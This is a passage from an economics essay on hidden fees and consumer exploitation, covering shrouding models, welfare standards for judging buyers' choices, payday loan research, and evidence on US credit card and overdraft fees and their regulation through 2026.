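where e is the cost of avoiding the add-on and p̄ is the most that a firm can charge for it. If only 40 per cent of guests were naive, the room would cost $92, an educated guest would face a total of $102, and Transparent would win her business. In the model, hotels would then openly charge $90 for the room and $10 for the extras.

Learning makes shrouding harder to sustain. Gabaix and Laibson extend the model to buyers who face the add-on several times and become sophisticated after paying for it a few times. If every guest gets four chances to buy and naive guests pay three times before they learn, the share of naive guests needed for shrouding rises from one half to two-thirds. If they learn after paying twice, no share is large enough. Gabaix and Laibson therefore expect particular hidden fees to have a life cycle, but they also expect firms to invent new ones, new buyers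 to arrive and old buyers to forget.

Firms may also stay silent about a hidden charge because revealing it would put people off the product altogether. Suppose that two firms sell identical products that cost $20 to supply and are worth $24 to buyers, with a price floor of $0 and a hidden charge of $30. Each firm earns $10 on half the buyers, or $5 per buyer in the market. A firm that revealed the charge could ask for no more than $24 in total, so it would earn only $4 per buyer even if it won every customer, and it stays silent. With three firms, each earns only $3.33 per buyer in the market by staying silent, so one of them will earn more by revealing the charge, and in this example the added competition protects consumers.

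If a product is worth less than it costs to supply, the number of firms does not affect whether deception persists. Informed buyers would never pay enough to cover the cost, so no firm can profit by informing them. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2012), in *The Market for Deceptive Products*, conclude that deception is most stable for products that could not survive without it. A better alternative can help keep a bad product on the market. Sophisticated buyers switch to the better product, and if sellers of that product compete fiercely, a firm that exposed the bad one would send its remaining customers to a product with almost no margin. Heidhues and colleagues apply this to managed investment funds, which sell alongside cheap index funds.

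Advisers who earn commission may not protect naive buyers much. In a model by Takeshi Murooka, brokers fail to warn customers precisely when the hidden charge is large, because the deceptive firm can then pay them more than they would earn by attracting customers with honest advice.

Laibson reports two experiments with online auctions that suggest hiding a charge pays some sellers but not others. In one, Hossain and Morgan ran 80 eBay auctions with randomly chosen shipping charges. Revenue, including shipping, was $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14 with a $3.99 charge. If buyers had added the charge to their bids when working out the cost, they would have bid $3.99 less and revenue would have been the same.

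Brown, Hossain and Morgan then ran 76 auctions of iPods. Each extra dollar of shipping raised revenue by $1.13 when buyers saw the charge only at checkout, and by 66 cents when it appeared at the top of the page. Disclosure by itself raised revenue by $6.99. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that sellers gained by disclosing charges below about $15 and by hiding larger ones. Sellers with low shipping charges therefore have a reason to disclose them, much as Shapiro would expect. However, the researchers chose what to disclose, so the auctions test how buyers respond, not whether ordinary sellers would disclose their charges voluntarily.

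### New charges, more rivals and better data

Heidhues and colleagues show that a price floor can give a firm a reason to pay to develop a hidden charge, even if rivals can copy it the next month. In the earlier example, two firms have a $0 floor and a $30 hidden charge. If one invents another $5 fee and the other copies it, both firms' margins rise from $10 to $15, because neither can cut the anticipated price below the floor to compete the extra money away. If one instead makes the product $5 better and the other copies that, neither can charge more or gain customers. Without a price floor, a firm gains nothing from either kind of innovation if rivals can copy it completely.

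A firm may even want its rivals to copy a new fee. In the example with three firms, one would have revealed the charge because it could earn $4 per buyer by doing so and only $3.33 by keeping quiet. Once all three have the extra fee, each earns $5 by keeping quiet, so the deception is stable again. The model exaggerates the contrast, because a better product can also attract people who were not buying before. Heidhues and colleagues find that for small innovations the incentive still favours the new fee, provided that the price floor is below what a monopolist would charge.

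All of this assumes that one firm's announcement informs every buyer. Heidhues and Kőszegi contrast it with the opposite assumption, that one firm's obscure pricing confuses every buyer. Suppose two firms honestly charge $25 and earn $5 per customer. One of them could confuse the buyers, advertise a price of $0 and add the $30 later. It would keep at least half the market and earn $10 per customer, so honest pricing would not last. If t were $15, the firms would already earn $15 per customer honestly, so they would have no reason to confuse anyone.

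On this assumption, stronger competition produces more confusion. Similarly, in Bruce Carlin's 2009 model, firms choose how complicated to make their prices, and each is more likely to choose complexity when there are more firms. Competition has the opposite effect in other models. If misleading health claims raise demand for a whole industry, each firm would rather let others pay for them, and this incentive grows with the number of firms.

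Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no research on which assumption fits which markets, but they suspect that firms can profit more easily from confusing consumers than from educating them. A firm that charges everyone the same price must cut its margin on all its customers to win the few it has educated, but it can profit even if it confuses only a few.

Information about customers can weaken competition further. *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (Johnen, 2019) models firms that learn from past purchases which of their own customers are naive. Suppose that half of a firm's customers are naive and that t = 0. A rival that cannot tell them apart would attract both kinds, so it must charge at least $5 to break even. The informed firm can charge its naive customers the same $5 price, collect $35 in total from each and make a $15 profit. If all its customers were naive, it would have nothing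 to learn and the rival would compete this profit away. Firms therefore prefer a mixture, and a public campaign that educates only some consumers can raise profits.

### Cravings

Nearly all these models are about buyers who misjudge a price or their own future behaviour. In Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), for instance, borrowers have consistent preferences but may overestimate how patient they will be. Mollie, the gambler, differs from these buyers because she knows she will lose.

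The theorem on money pumps also fits her case poorly. It assumes time-separable preferences, but with habits and addictions, today's pleasure depends on past consumption. Lower prices are also doubtful compensation for people who struggle to resist a product. A $30 refund makes up for a $30 hidden fee, but cheaper alcohol may lead a heavy drinker to drink more.

Part of addiction does fit the framework. Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest treating the cigarettes that a person will later crave as the additional price of smoking one now. They point to data on American cigarette demand, in which smokers' responses to current and future prices suggest that they underestimate how addictive the next cigarette will be. This describes somebody who starts smoking believing that stopping will be easy, but not the same person twenty years later, who knows the full price of each packet and has already failed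 to give up several times.

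## How to judge that a buyer was exploited

The usual standard in economics for what serves buyers is their own choices, a view called consumer sovereignty. By this standard, a long-time smoker who has failed to give up and buys another packet is better off with the cigarettes than with the money. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, breaks the view down into three premises: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgements come from stable and coherent preferences, and we choose in order to benefit ourselves. Together, these premises let economists replace an argument about values with a question of fact. They can determine whether a salad is better for somebody than a sandwich by finding out which she would choose.

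We cannot identify exploitation by the standard of consumer sovereignty, because it counts every voluntary purchase as a benefit. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proves that competitive markets are Pareto optimal, in a generalised sense, for almost any pattern of behaviour, however inconsistent, as long as every choice counts as a guide to welfare. Ordinary market failures aside, we can therefore find fault with the outcome only after deciding that some choices should not count.

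Anyone who accuses a firm of exploiting a buyer therefore needs a reason to disregard at least one of the buyer's choices. Akerlof and Shiller don't give one when they appeal to results that "no one could possibly want."

### One cinnamon roll, several verdicts

Suppose Ruth buys an 880-calorie Cinnabon roll on her way to catch a flight. It gives her 8 units of pleasure now, after allowing for the price, and she expects it to do 12 units of harm to her health later. She has the same present bias as the buyer in the earlier example (β = ½). The day before, she values the roll at ½ × (8 − 12) = −2 and plans to walk past, but at the counter she values it at 8 − ½ × 12 = +2.

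In one version of the story, Ruth knows what is in the roll, and its true harm to her is 12 units. In another, she badly underestimates the calories, and the true harm is 20. Had she known this, she would have valued the roll at 8 − ½ × 20 = −2 even at the counter, and would not have bought it.

Bernheim and Rangel would judge the purchase in two steps. They first discard any choice a person made while misunderstanding the options, for example because she overlooked or forgot something. They then compare the remaining choices. One option is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is also available. If the remaining choices conflict, they leave the question open. Bernheim gives the example of somebody whose lowest acceptable price for an object varies from $3 to $5, depending on how the question is put. He concludes only that owning the object is worth between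 $3 and $5 to that person.

When Ruth underestimates the calories, her purchase counts as a mistake under this method. The method excludes her uninformed choice, and with the right information she would refuse the roll both at the counter and the day before. Bernheim and Rangel compare such cases to American visitors in Britain who look left and step into the road, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit by a car. But when Ruth knows the calories, she has made no factual error on either day, and the method gives no verdict because her two choices conflict.

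Bernheim and Rangel point out that asking Ruth which of her two choices she stands by doesn't settle anything, because she has to answer at some particular time. If she answers the day before, she answers as the planner, when she can't smell the cinnamon.

A simpler standard is what a fully informed buyer would choose at the counter. Ruth would still buy the roll in the first version, so it served her, and would refuse it in the second. The standard gives an answer in both versions, but only by assuming that her preference at the moment of purchase is the one that counts. Its practical advantage is that researchers can sometimes observe informed buyers directly. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues found that pharmacists chose national brands of headache remedy over store brands 9 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the average shopper.

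Economists who study self-control more often judge by people's long-run plans. This means removing the extra discount β, so the roll leaves Ruth worse off whether she knows the calories (8 − 12 = −4) or not (8 − 20 = −12). But it is hard to justify favoring the long-run plan over the choice made in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would defend the choice made in the moment, arguing that we appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of us.

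Using reported well-being avoids relying on people's choices. Ruth would probably give a high score while eating and a lower one when she next saw her doctor. A researcher must decide how much each answer counts, and Bernheim objects that the answers don't show how to do this. He also doubts that words like "happy" cover everything people care about. A woman at a party may say truthfully that wine would make her happier than soda, but choose soda because she has to drive home. He accepts that such reports can help predict what people would choose if they understood their options.

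| Standard | Ruth knows the calories | Ruth underestimates them |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual purchase | Better off | Better off |
| Bernheim and Rangel | No verdict | Worse off |
| Fully informed choice at the counter | Better off | Worse off |
| Her long-run plan | Worse off | Worse off |
| Reported well-being | Depends on when we ask and how we weigh the answers | The same |

The standards that can overrule a purchase mostly give the same verdict on mistakes but differ on temptation. Addiction may be an exception. In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. They would therefore disregard choices that an addict makes when those cues are present, even if he knows all the facts about the product. This fits the evidence that how much people want something can differ from how much they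 like it. The argument is harder to apply to Ruth, because the smell of cinnamon predicts fairly accurately how the roll will taste.

### The case for trusting the buyer

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that even addicts may be choosing what is best for them. In their model, the accumulated effects of past smoking make the smoker worse off but also make the next cigarette more valuable to him, so he keeps smoking. He foresees both effects and starts only if he expects a life with cigarettes to be better than one without. He may still be unhappy. Becker and Murphy thought that people often become addicted after something like a divorce or a death, and that they would be even unhappier if somebody took the product away.

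If smokers look ahead like this, they should cut down as soon as they learn that prices will rise next year. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman later found signs of this in American cigarette sales, which is evidence against the view that smokers simply ignore the future. But Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi argued in 2001 that smokers with present bias would also cut down in advance, so the sales figures cannot rule out a self-control problem. A more direct test is whether people will pay for help in resisting temptation later. The smoker in Becker and Murphy's model would pay nothing, because he expects to agree with his own future decisions.

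The economist Robert Sugden rejects the search for a buyer's real preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that economists who correct people's "mistakes" implicitly imagine a perfectly rational person trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, but psychologists have found no such person. If Ruth's preferences depend on where she is and what she can smell, she may have no deeper preference about cinnamon rolls for an economist to recover.

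In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden extends this criticism to Bernheim and Rangel's method. In one experiment, Bernheim and two colleagues described the same investment either by its final payout or by its rate of return. When people who did not understand compound interest valued the investment differently under the two descriptions, the researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that payouts and rates of return are like two languages, and neither is more correct than the other.

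Johanna Thoma (2020) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives Sugden's criticism, and Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the general idea of correcting preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. Sugden's criticism is strongest for cases like Ruth's when she knows the calories, and much weaker for hidden charges. A hotel guest who doesn't know about a $20 parking fee has a false belief about her bill, and we can establish that without any theory of her deeper preferences. Sugden himself doesn't object to correcting somebody who has simply misremembered which fruit is in which box.

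Sugden would judge markets by the opportunities they offer. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You can be confident that a bigger pension is better without knowing whether you will spend it at 75 on a cruise or on a home for stray dogs. Similarly, he thinks people have good reason to want markets that give them more options, even if their tastes are unstable. By this standard, a bakery at the airport benefits Ruth, whatever she does there.

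He does not conclude that firms should be free to mislead people. Most of us would admit that we don't read all the small print in an insurance contract, so we might well want a regulator to make sellers display the most important clauses prominently. He objects to rules that correct errors that buyers do not recognise as errors, such as fuel-economy standards based on the claim that motorists neglect running costs. He also concedes that his book may have been too quick to doubt that people often acknowledge self-control problems. If many do, his approach gives less reason to oppose limits they would choose for themselves.

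Paternalism means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that to do this well, an official would need to know how strong each person's bias is, whether other biases offset it, and what the person already does to control it. If Ruth makes up for her airport roll by skipping dessert on the days she flies, a tax on the rolls would correct a problem she has already corrected. Rizzo and Whitman also deny that inconsistency is irrational in itself, or that a conflict between an impulse and a plan shows that the impulse is wrong and the plan is right.

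Edward Glaeser, in *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006), accepts that consumers make mistakes but argues that officials and voters make them too, with less reason to correct them. A shopper bears the consequences of her own bad choice, while an official who writes a bad rule usually loses very little, and a single voter has almost no incentive to study the rule. An industry may also find it cheaper to mislead a few officials than millions of customers.

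These are good reasons for caution about remedies, but a firm can exploit its customers even when any available regulation would make matters worse. Glaeser's comparison also depends on the purchase. Shoppers have a strong incentive to choose well when mistakes are expensive and they discover them in time to choose differently. Somebody who takes out one mortgage in her life gets little chance to learn, while a regulator can examine thousands. Rizzo and Whitman's demand for knowledge is harder to answer in general, but researchers can sometimes measure the relevant bias.

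### Are payday loans predatory?

*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examines whether American payday loans exploit borrowers. These small loans are due in one payment, typically on the borrower's next payday. A typical loan costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, or 391 per cent a year, and borrowers take out another within 30 days more than 80 per cent of the time. Critics say that borrowers don't foresee getting trapped in debt, while lenders' defenders say that people pay so much because they badly need the money.

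The researchers surveyed customers at 41 shops in Indiana in early 2019 and analysed the answers of 1,205. They asked each customer how likely she was to take out another payday loan in the next eight weeks, then checked a state database that covers every payday lender to see whether she did. On average, borrowers put the chance at 70 per cent, and 74 per cent of those who received no reward borrowed again. Borrowers with three or fewer loans in the previous six months underestimated the chance by 20 percentage points. More experienced borrowers were right on average, probably because they had learned from earlier loans, although the survey did not follow the same people as they gained experience.

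The second part of the experiment tested whether borrowers wanted to restrain themselves. The researchers offered some of them $100 if they stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks, and asked everyone how much guaranteed money they would accept instead. Some people's answers determined what they received, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

To interpret the answers, we need to know what the offer would be worth to somebody who trusted her future decisions. A $100 reward for not borrowing is equivalent to a $100 gift combined with a $100 charge for borrowing. The average customer expected the reward to cut her chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent. She would therefore expect to pay the charge half the time, at an average cost of $50. In another 20 per cent of cases she would give up a loan to avoid the charge. Each loan given up might be worth anything from nothing to $100 to her,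 or about $50 on average, which adds $10. The offer is then worth

$100 − $50 − $10 = $40

Borrowers valued the reward at $52 on average, which meant they were willing to give up an extra $12 for an incentive to borrow less. Dislike of risk cannot explain this, because it would make an uncertain reward less attractive, and the same people valued a coin toss for $100 at only $42. Fifty-four per cent also said that they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt. Becker and Murphy's theory rules out giving up money for help to borrow less, and Sugden had doubted that many people would acknowledge such a problem in themselves.

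Borrowers were much worse at predicting the effect of the reward. They expected it to reduce borrowing by 20 percentage points, but it reduced borrowing by only about 4. Allcott and colleagues suggest that some people forgot about the reward. The calculation above doesn't require correct predictions, but it does require people to have honestly reported what they expected. If they exaggerated the effect they expected, the estimates of their present bias would change considerably.

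Whether the loans are "predatory" depends on what the word means. If it means that lenders profit from people who don't know what they are getting into, it fits some new borrowers but few experienced ones. If it means that lenders profit from a weakness that borrowers recognise in themselves, the evidence is much stronger. If it means that people would be better off without the loans, the study suggests the opposite. In the main version of the model, borrowers got 89 to 96 per cent of the benefit that somebody without present bias would get, judged by the borrowers' own long-run plans. A ban made them worse off, while limits on repeat borrowing helped in some versions of the model.

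That last result applies only to a market that already had caps on loan size and clear disclosure of fees, and it takes people's need for cash as given. Someone who has to borrow $400 for a car repair may benefit from the loan even if earlier overspending is why she has no savings.

The researchers also asked 103 academics, regulators and other specialists to predict the results. On average, the experts expected borrowers to underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points, but the actual figure was 4. The experts' error about borrowers was larger than the least experienced borrowers' error about their own chances. Of the experts, 56 per cent thought a ban would help consumers. This is good evidence for the warnings from Glaeser and from Rizzo and Whitman, at least about people who judge a market from outside without measuring what its customers expect.

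### Tests for real markets

Few markets have data as good as Indiana's loan database, but researchers can often answer some of the following questions without a theory of anyone's true preferences.

1. **Do buyers foresee what they will pay and do?** If most of them err in the same direction, they are making a mistake. If their errors cancel out, they may just be uncertain.
2. **Do they choose differently once they know more?** Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse, in which information about fees and repeat borrowing led payday customers to borrow less. Comparing ordinary buyers with experts is a substitute when nobody has run an experiment.
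3. **Would they give something up to limit their own later choices?** This question can identify people like Mollie, the gambler, who has nothing left to learn about the odds. A refusal is weaker evidence, because people may want help with self-control and still need flexibility. Many payday borrowers wanted more motivation to stay out of debt but thought that limits on repeat borrowing would be bad for them.
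4. **Does the seller's profit depend on the weakness?** If Cinnabon would sell just as many rolls with the calorie count above the till, it gains nothing from customers' ignorance, even if some of them regret the purchase.
5. **Do these buyers end up worse off than informed buyers would?** They may not, if competition returns a hidden charge to them through lower visible prices.

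## Bank overdraft and credit card fees

Two replies to Akerlof and Shiller are that buyers learn to avoid hidden fees and that competition removes them. Bank accounts and credit cards are a good test of both, because customers face the same fees month after month and banks record every payment. People usually choose an account or a card by its visible price, which is often zero, and discover the other charges later. A cardholder who misses the due date owes a late fee. A bank charges an overdraft fee when it makes a payment that takes an account below zero, and a non-sufficient funds (NSF) fee when it refuses the payment. Many American banks have charged about $35 for either.

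### Learning, forgetting and automatic payment

In *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, Agarwal, Driscoll, Gabaix and Laibson (2013) studied four million monthly statements from about 128,000 accounts at a large US bank between 2002 and 2004. Gabaix and Laibson had earlier built the model of shrouding. New accounts paid about $14 a month in fees for late payments, cash advances and spending over the credit limit. These fees fell by about 75 per cent over the first four years of an account. The share of accounts paying a late fee in a given month fell from 27 per cent at the start to 19 per cent after one year and 7 per cent after four years.

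Paying a fee seems to make people more careful for a while. Customers who had paid a late fee one month were about 40 per cent less likely than average to pay one the next month, and they were especially likely to pay their next bill more than two weeks early. But the effect faded by 10 to 20 per cent a month, which would leave only 7 to 28 per cent of it after a year. Agarwal and colleagues compare this to drivers who slow down for a few weeks after a speeding ticket.

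Higher-income customers learned more than twice as fast as lower-income ones and forgot at most half as fast. Fees eventually fell by about 70 per cent in every group, but lower-income customers took longer to get there and presumably paid more fees in the meantime.

Most of the evidence is against another explanation for the fall, that customers open a card when money is short and pay fewer fees as their finances recover. Credit scores barely changed with the age of an account, and late fees fell about as much among customers who were using less than half their credit limit. But the data don't show what customers knew or noticed, and the researchers call their findings "suggestive correlations".

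*How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) tracked nearly 250,000 British credit cards opened with five issuers in 2013 and 2014. Late fees again peaked in the first month and then fell sharply, but the entire fall came from customers who set up an automatic payment in the month after missing a payment. Customers who kept paying manually still had about a 20 per cent chance of a late fee each month, as high as before their first fee.

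Averages can hide this kind of split. Suppose that 100 customers each have a 20 per cent chance of paying late, and half of them switch to automatic payment. The average chance of paying late falls to about 10 per cent, although nobody has become better at remembering to pay.

In the first version of their British study, Gathergood and colleagues said that consumers do not learn to avoid late fees. Their referees objected that setting up an automatic payment is a way of learning, and the published version leaves the question open. The objection is reasonable, since customers who set up automatic payments after a fee were making sure they would not pay another. It is much harder to argue that the other customers learned anything. Automatic payment can't explain much of the earlier American decline in fees, because few US issuers offered it then. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the people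 who were good at remembering to pay in the early 2000s may be the ones who would automate their payments today.

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, learning can end shrouding only if enough customers learn, so the share who learn matters more than how much customers learn on average. If some never learn, a hidden fee can last even when no new customers arrive. The British customers who did not adopt automatic payment had lower debts than the adopters and made slightly higher repayments, so they were not short of money. The adopters tended to live in areas with higher incomes and more education. Issuers offered automatic payment free on every card, even though it protected customers from the issuers' fees. This may not have cost issuers much, because customers who automate only the minimum payment may repay more slowly and owe more interest.

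Learning about a fee also helps only those who can avoid it. Greene, Falgout and Silberman (2024), in *Responding to Reform*, surveyed Americans about their most recent overdraft. Of those who had paid a fee, 51 per cent had not realised their balance was too low, 26 per cent had taken a chance and 18 per cent knew they would overdraw. Frequent overdrafters were more likely to have known the risk. Sixty per cent said they would rather pay the fee than have the bank refuse the payment. As with payday loans, the customers who pay most often do not always misunderstand the terms.

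### Why banks keep quiet about the price

Even if customers underestimate what overdrafts cost, a bank with cheaper ones might not advertise them. An experiment with Yapi Kredi, one of Turkey's largest banks, shows why. In *Unshrouding*, Alan, Cemalcılar and colleagues worked with the bank to text 108,000 customers between September and December 2012. All had accounts with an overdraft facility but had not used it in the previous few months. Overdrafts cost 60 per cent a year, substantially more than credit card borrowing. Some randomly chosen customers received an offer of half-price overdrafts, others a message that mentioned overdrafts but not their price, and others a message about something else, such as using a debit card.

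Customers offered the discount were 1.2 percentage points less likely to overdraw than those whose message mentioned overdrafts but not the price, against a baseline of 31 per cent. Messages that only reminded people they could overdraw raised use by about 0.9 points compared with messages that did not mention overdrafts. Together, these results suggest that customers offered half-price overdrafts used them about as much as they would have if the bank had not mentioned overdrafts.

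Standard economics has trouble explaining why a lower price would reduce demand. The researchers argue that any mention of the price, even a reduced one, reminded people that overdrafts are expensive. The discount reduced overdrafts more when the bank combined it with a discount on debit card purchases or automatic bill payments, perhaps because this drew attention to the transactions that might cause an overdraft. Discounts on those services alone did not reduce their use. The effects disappeared soon after the messages stopped, so customers did not learn much from the campaign.

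The discount was a poor deal for the bank, which would normally cut a price to sell more. Of every 100 customers, about 31 would overdraw at full price after an ordinary message, and about 30 at half price after the discount offer. If they borrowed the same amounts, the bank's overdraft revenue would fall by slightly more than half.

Alan and colleagues conclude that banks have little reason to reveal overdraft prices, which fits Gabaix and Laibson's curse of debiasing. Their experiment supports only part of this conclusion. Everyone who received the advertisement was already a customer, so the experiment shows what a bank loses on existing customers but not how many people a cheaper overdraft would attract from other banks. A large enough gain in new customers could still make the advertisement worthwhile.

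### Do capped fees reappear elsewhere?

Even if banks never compete on hidden fees, competition could return the money to customers through lower visible prices. The American credit card market of the 1980s should have favored this, with about 4,000 issuers and no regulatory barrier to entry. But in *The Failure of Competition in the Credit Card Market* (1991), the economist Lawrence Ausubel found that major issuers earned three to five times the ordinary rate of return in banking from 1983 to 1988. Card interest rates hardly moved when banks' borrowing costs changed.

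Part of Ausubel's explanation was that many people choose a card without expecting to borrow on it, but then do. They pay little attention to the interest rate, so a bank that cuts its rate wins few of them. The cut is more likely to attract people who already plan to borrow heavily, who are often worse risks. Competition among thousands of banks does little for customers if no bank gains by lowering its interest rate.

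The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 provided a more direct test. It limited late fees and stopped banks from charging for spending over the credit limit unless the customer had agreed to it. The American Bankers Association argued that banks would make up the lost revenue by charging higher interest or lending less. The safety-in-markets result also implies that capping hidden fees should raise visible prices.

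Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues tested this in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012. The Act covered consumer cards but not small business cards, which the same banks issued in much the same way. Both kinds had followed similar trends before the Act, so the researchers used the business cards to estimate what would have happened to consumer cards without it.

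They estimated that the Act cut fees by $22.58 per account a year, or $11.9 billion across the country. Customers with low credit scores saved $57.69 per account, compared with $7.59 for everyone else. The best estimate was that higher interest charges offset approximately none of these savings, although the data could not exclude an offset of up to 61 per cent. Even at that upper limit, customers would have kept more than $4 billion a year. Credit limits did not fall, but the estimate for new accounts was too imprecise to show whether banks became more reluctant to issue cards.

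Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues point out that a cap can reduce total costs only if competition is imperfect and customers do not fully notice the fees. Perfect competition would force banks to raise another price, and fully attentive customers would care only about the total. In *Credit Card Pricing*, Oren Bar-Gill and Ryan Bubb compared card contracts before and after the new rules and also found that annual fees and interest rates changed little while the capped fees fell. They show that market power could produce this result.

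The Act also required statements to show how much a customer would save by paying off the balance in three years. This disclosure saved customers at most about $57 million a year in interest, less than a hundredth of what the fee limits saved. The difference suggests that information alone is a weak remedy, although the comparison is a little unfair because the two measures addressed different problems.

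Banks can sometimes recover some of the revenue they lose to a fee cap. When another law limited what merchants pay banks for debit card transactions, banks recovered about 30 per cent of the lost revenue, according to a study that Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues cite. In Turkey, bank shares fell by 1.4 per cent after the announcement of a ceiling on overdraft prices, and by 2.1 per cent at the bank that relied most on overdrafts, so investors evidently did not expect the banks to recover all the lost revenue.

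Banks can also respond to fee caps by serving fewer people. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Dlugosz, Melzer and Morgan (2021) studied what happened when American banks were freed from certain caps on overdraft fees. The banks raised their fees, but they also covered more overdrafts and supplied more accounts, and more low-income households opened one. The increase in account ownership lasted, which suggests that these households still valued their accounts after learning what they cost. Some of the hidden revenue therefore seems to have reached customers as easier access to banking, which would not show up in a comparison of prices.

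The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, tried to cap credit card late fees at $8, when the average was $32, but the rule never took effect. According to Raw Story's *Banks cheer as Trump admin helps them cash in on Americans' empty accounts* (2026), a judge blocked the rule in May 2024, and a federal court threw it out in April 2025 after the CFPB, under new leadership, joined the industry in asking the court to do so.

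### The fall in American overdraft fees

Overdraft fees became common in the 1990s, as banks moved from monthly charges to "free" accounts. In 2009, regulators issued a rule requiring banks to get a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card payments. From 2015 to 2019, banks with more than $1 billion in assets still reported between $11 billion and $12 billion a year in overdraft and NSF fees. Revenue then fell by half in four years. The figures up to 2023 come from the CFPB's *Overdraft/NSF Revenue in 2023 down more than 50% versus pre-pandemic levels*. *Surveying The Changing Overdraft Fee Landscape* (Kurzendoerfer, 2025) gives the figure for 2024.

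| Year | Overdraft and NSF revenue at banks with over $1 billion in assets |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $11.96 billion |
| 2020 | $8.82 billion |
| 2021 | $8.76 billion |
| 2022 | $7.61 billion |
| 2023 | $5.83 billion |
| 2024 | $6.1 billion |

In December 2024 the CFPB finalised a rule that would have limited most overdraft fees at large institutions to $5, unless a bank could show higher costs or was willing to treat overdrafts as ordinary loans. Congress overturned the rule in 2025, before it took effect, and the CFPB cannot issue a similar one unless a new law authorises it (Congressional Research Service, *Overdraft*, 2025).

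The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, estimates that Americans paid $12.4 billion in overdraft and NSF fees in 2025. The estimate includes credit unions and small banks, which the table leaves out, so it does not show that fees had doubled since 2023. The group extrapolated it from an estimate of $12.1 billion for 2024, assuming that fees across the industry grew as fast as at the 20 largest consumer banks, which collected $4 billion in 2025. Greene and colleagues put the total for the whole industry at $7.9 billion in 2023. Fees can hardly have risen by half in one year when the larger banks' revenue rose by about 3 per cent, so at least one of these totals is probably very inaccurate.

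Three explanations for the fall have some support. Pandemic relief payments probably caused the first part of it by leaving people with more money in their accounts. But by the end of 2021 quarterly revenue had climbed back to nearly $2.5 billion, compared with about $3 billion before the pandemic. Relief payments cannot explain the second fall, which lasted five quarters in a row as banks reduced their fees, allowed customers an extra day to top up their accounts, or stopped charging for small overdrafts.

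Competition from new entrants may have contributed to banks' cuts in overdraft fees. Online-only "neobanks" were offering accounts without these fees, and S&P Global reported that they had attracted significant deposits. *Competition Drives Overdraft Overhaul*, by Curinos, credits technology and a new interest in customers' financial health more than regulation, although Curinos is a consultancy that works for banks. Ally, an online bank, dropped its overdraft fees in June 2021 (Mashayekhi, *Ally's move to eliminate overdraft fees puts more pressure on big banks*, 2021), six months before the CFPB published a critical report on banks' dependence on the fees and promised closer supervision. However, Aaron Klein calls the entrants "tiny" next to the whole banking system in *Getting over overdraft* (Brookings, 2022), and finds it hard to say whether banks were responding to competition, bad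 publicity or the threat of new rules.

Overdraft revenue began to rise in 2025, when federal regulators retreated but the neobanks were still operating. This is some evidence that the threat of new rules had helped keep fees down. Gandel and Gillison (2026), in *US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows*, calculate that banks collected $1.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than in early 2025. BMO Bank, which had cut its fee from $36 to $15, raised it to $20 in 2026 and began charging for smaller overdrafts.

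The rise may have other causes. Inflation had been outpacing wages since April 2026, so more people may have run short of money. In American Banker's *Overdraft fee income is on the rise at these big banks*, JPMorgan Chase and Citizens Bank said they had not changed their overdraft policies in the past year, and banks attributed the extra revenue to having more accounts. Revenue is still not much more than half its level before the pandemic, so most of the reduction has lasted even though regulators have retreated. That could be because of competition, or because banks expect the regulators to return. An adviser to banks told Gandel and Gillison that most did not want to introduce fees they would later have to reverse. Regulatory pressure looks like the most important cause of the second fall, but nobody has separated its effect from that of competition.

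Banks do not appear to have recovered the money through other account fees. Maintenance and cash machine fees came to $5.99 billion in 2019 and $6.04 billion in 2023. This resembles the result for the CARD Act, but the evidence is weaker because higher balances during the pandemic would have exempted some customers from maintenance fees, which could have hidden a fee increase.

Pagel, Sridhar and Williams (2026), in *Bank Fees and Household Financial Well-Being*, found that ending NSF fees helped households at all income levels, but that more lenient overdraft policies reduced overdraft fees only for wealthier households. Sridhar told *Money* that an extra day to top up an account helps people who have money elsewhere. In each year from 2021 to 2023, 17 per cent of households with checking accounts paid an overdraft or NSF fee, even as the total paid in these fees fell.

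### Large banks without overdraft fees

Ally, American Express, Capital One and Citibank charge no overdraft fees and are still in business. They are counterexamples to the claim that a firm must exploit its customers to survive. Klein notes, however, that Citibank, Capital One and Ally had collected relatively little from overdrafts before they abolished the fees. In 2019 Citibank took $109 million in overdraft and NSF fees, compared with $2.06 billion at JPMorgan Chase.

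Bank of America is a better test. It cut its overdraft fee from $35 to $10 in 2022 and abolished NSF fees. Its annual revenue from the two fell from $1.56 billion in 2019 to $140 million in 2023, yet it remains one of the country's largest banks. *The $12 Billion Overdraft Trap* (Saunders and Sanchez-Adams, 2026) quotes a statement in which Capital One says that dropping its fees attracted new customers, helped keep existing ones and made its operations simpler. The bank has obvious reasons to describe its decision this way, and it gives no figures.

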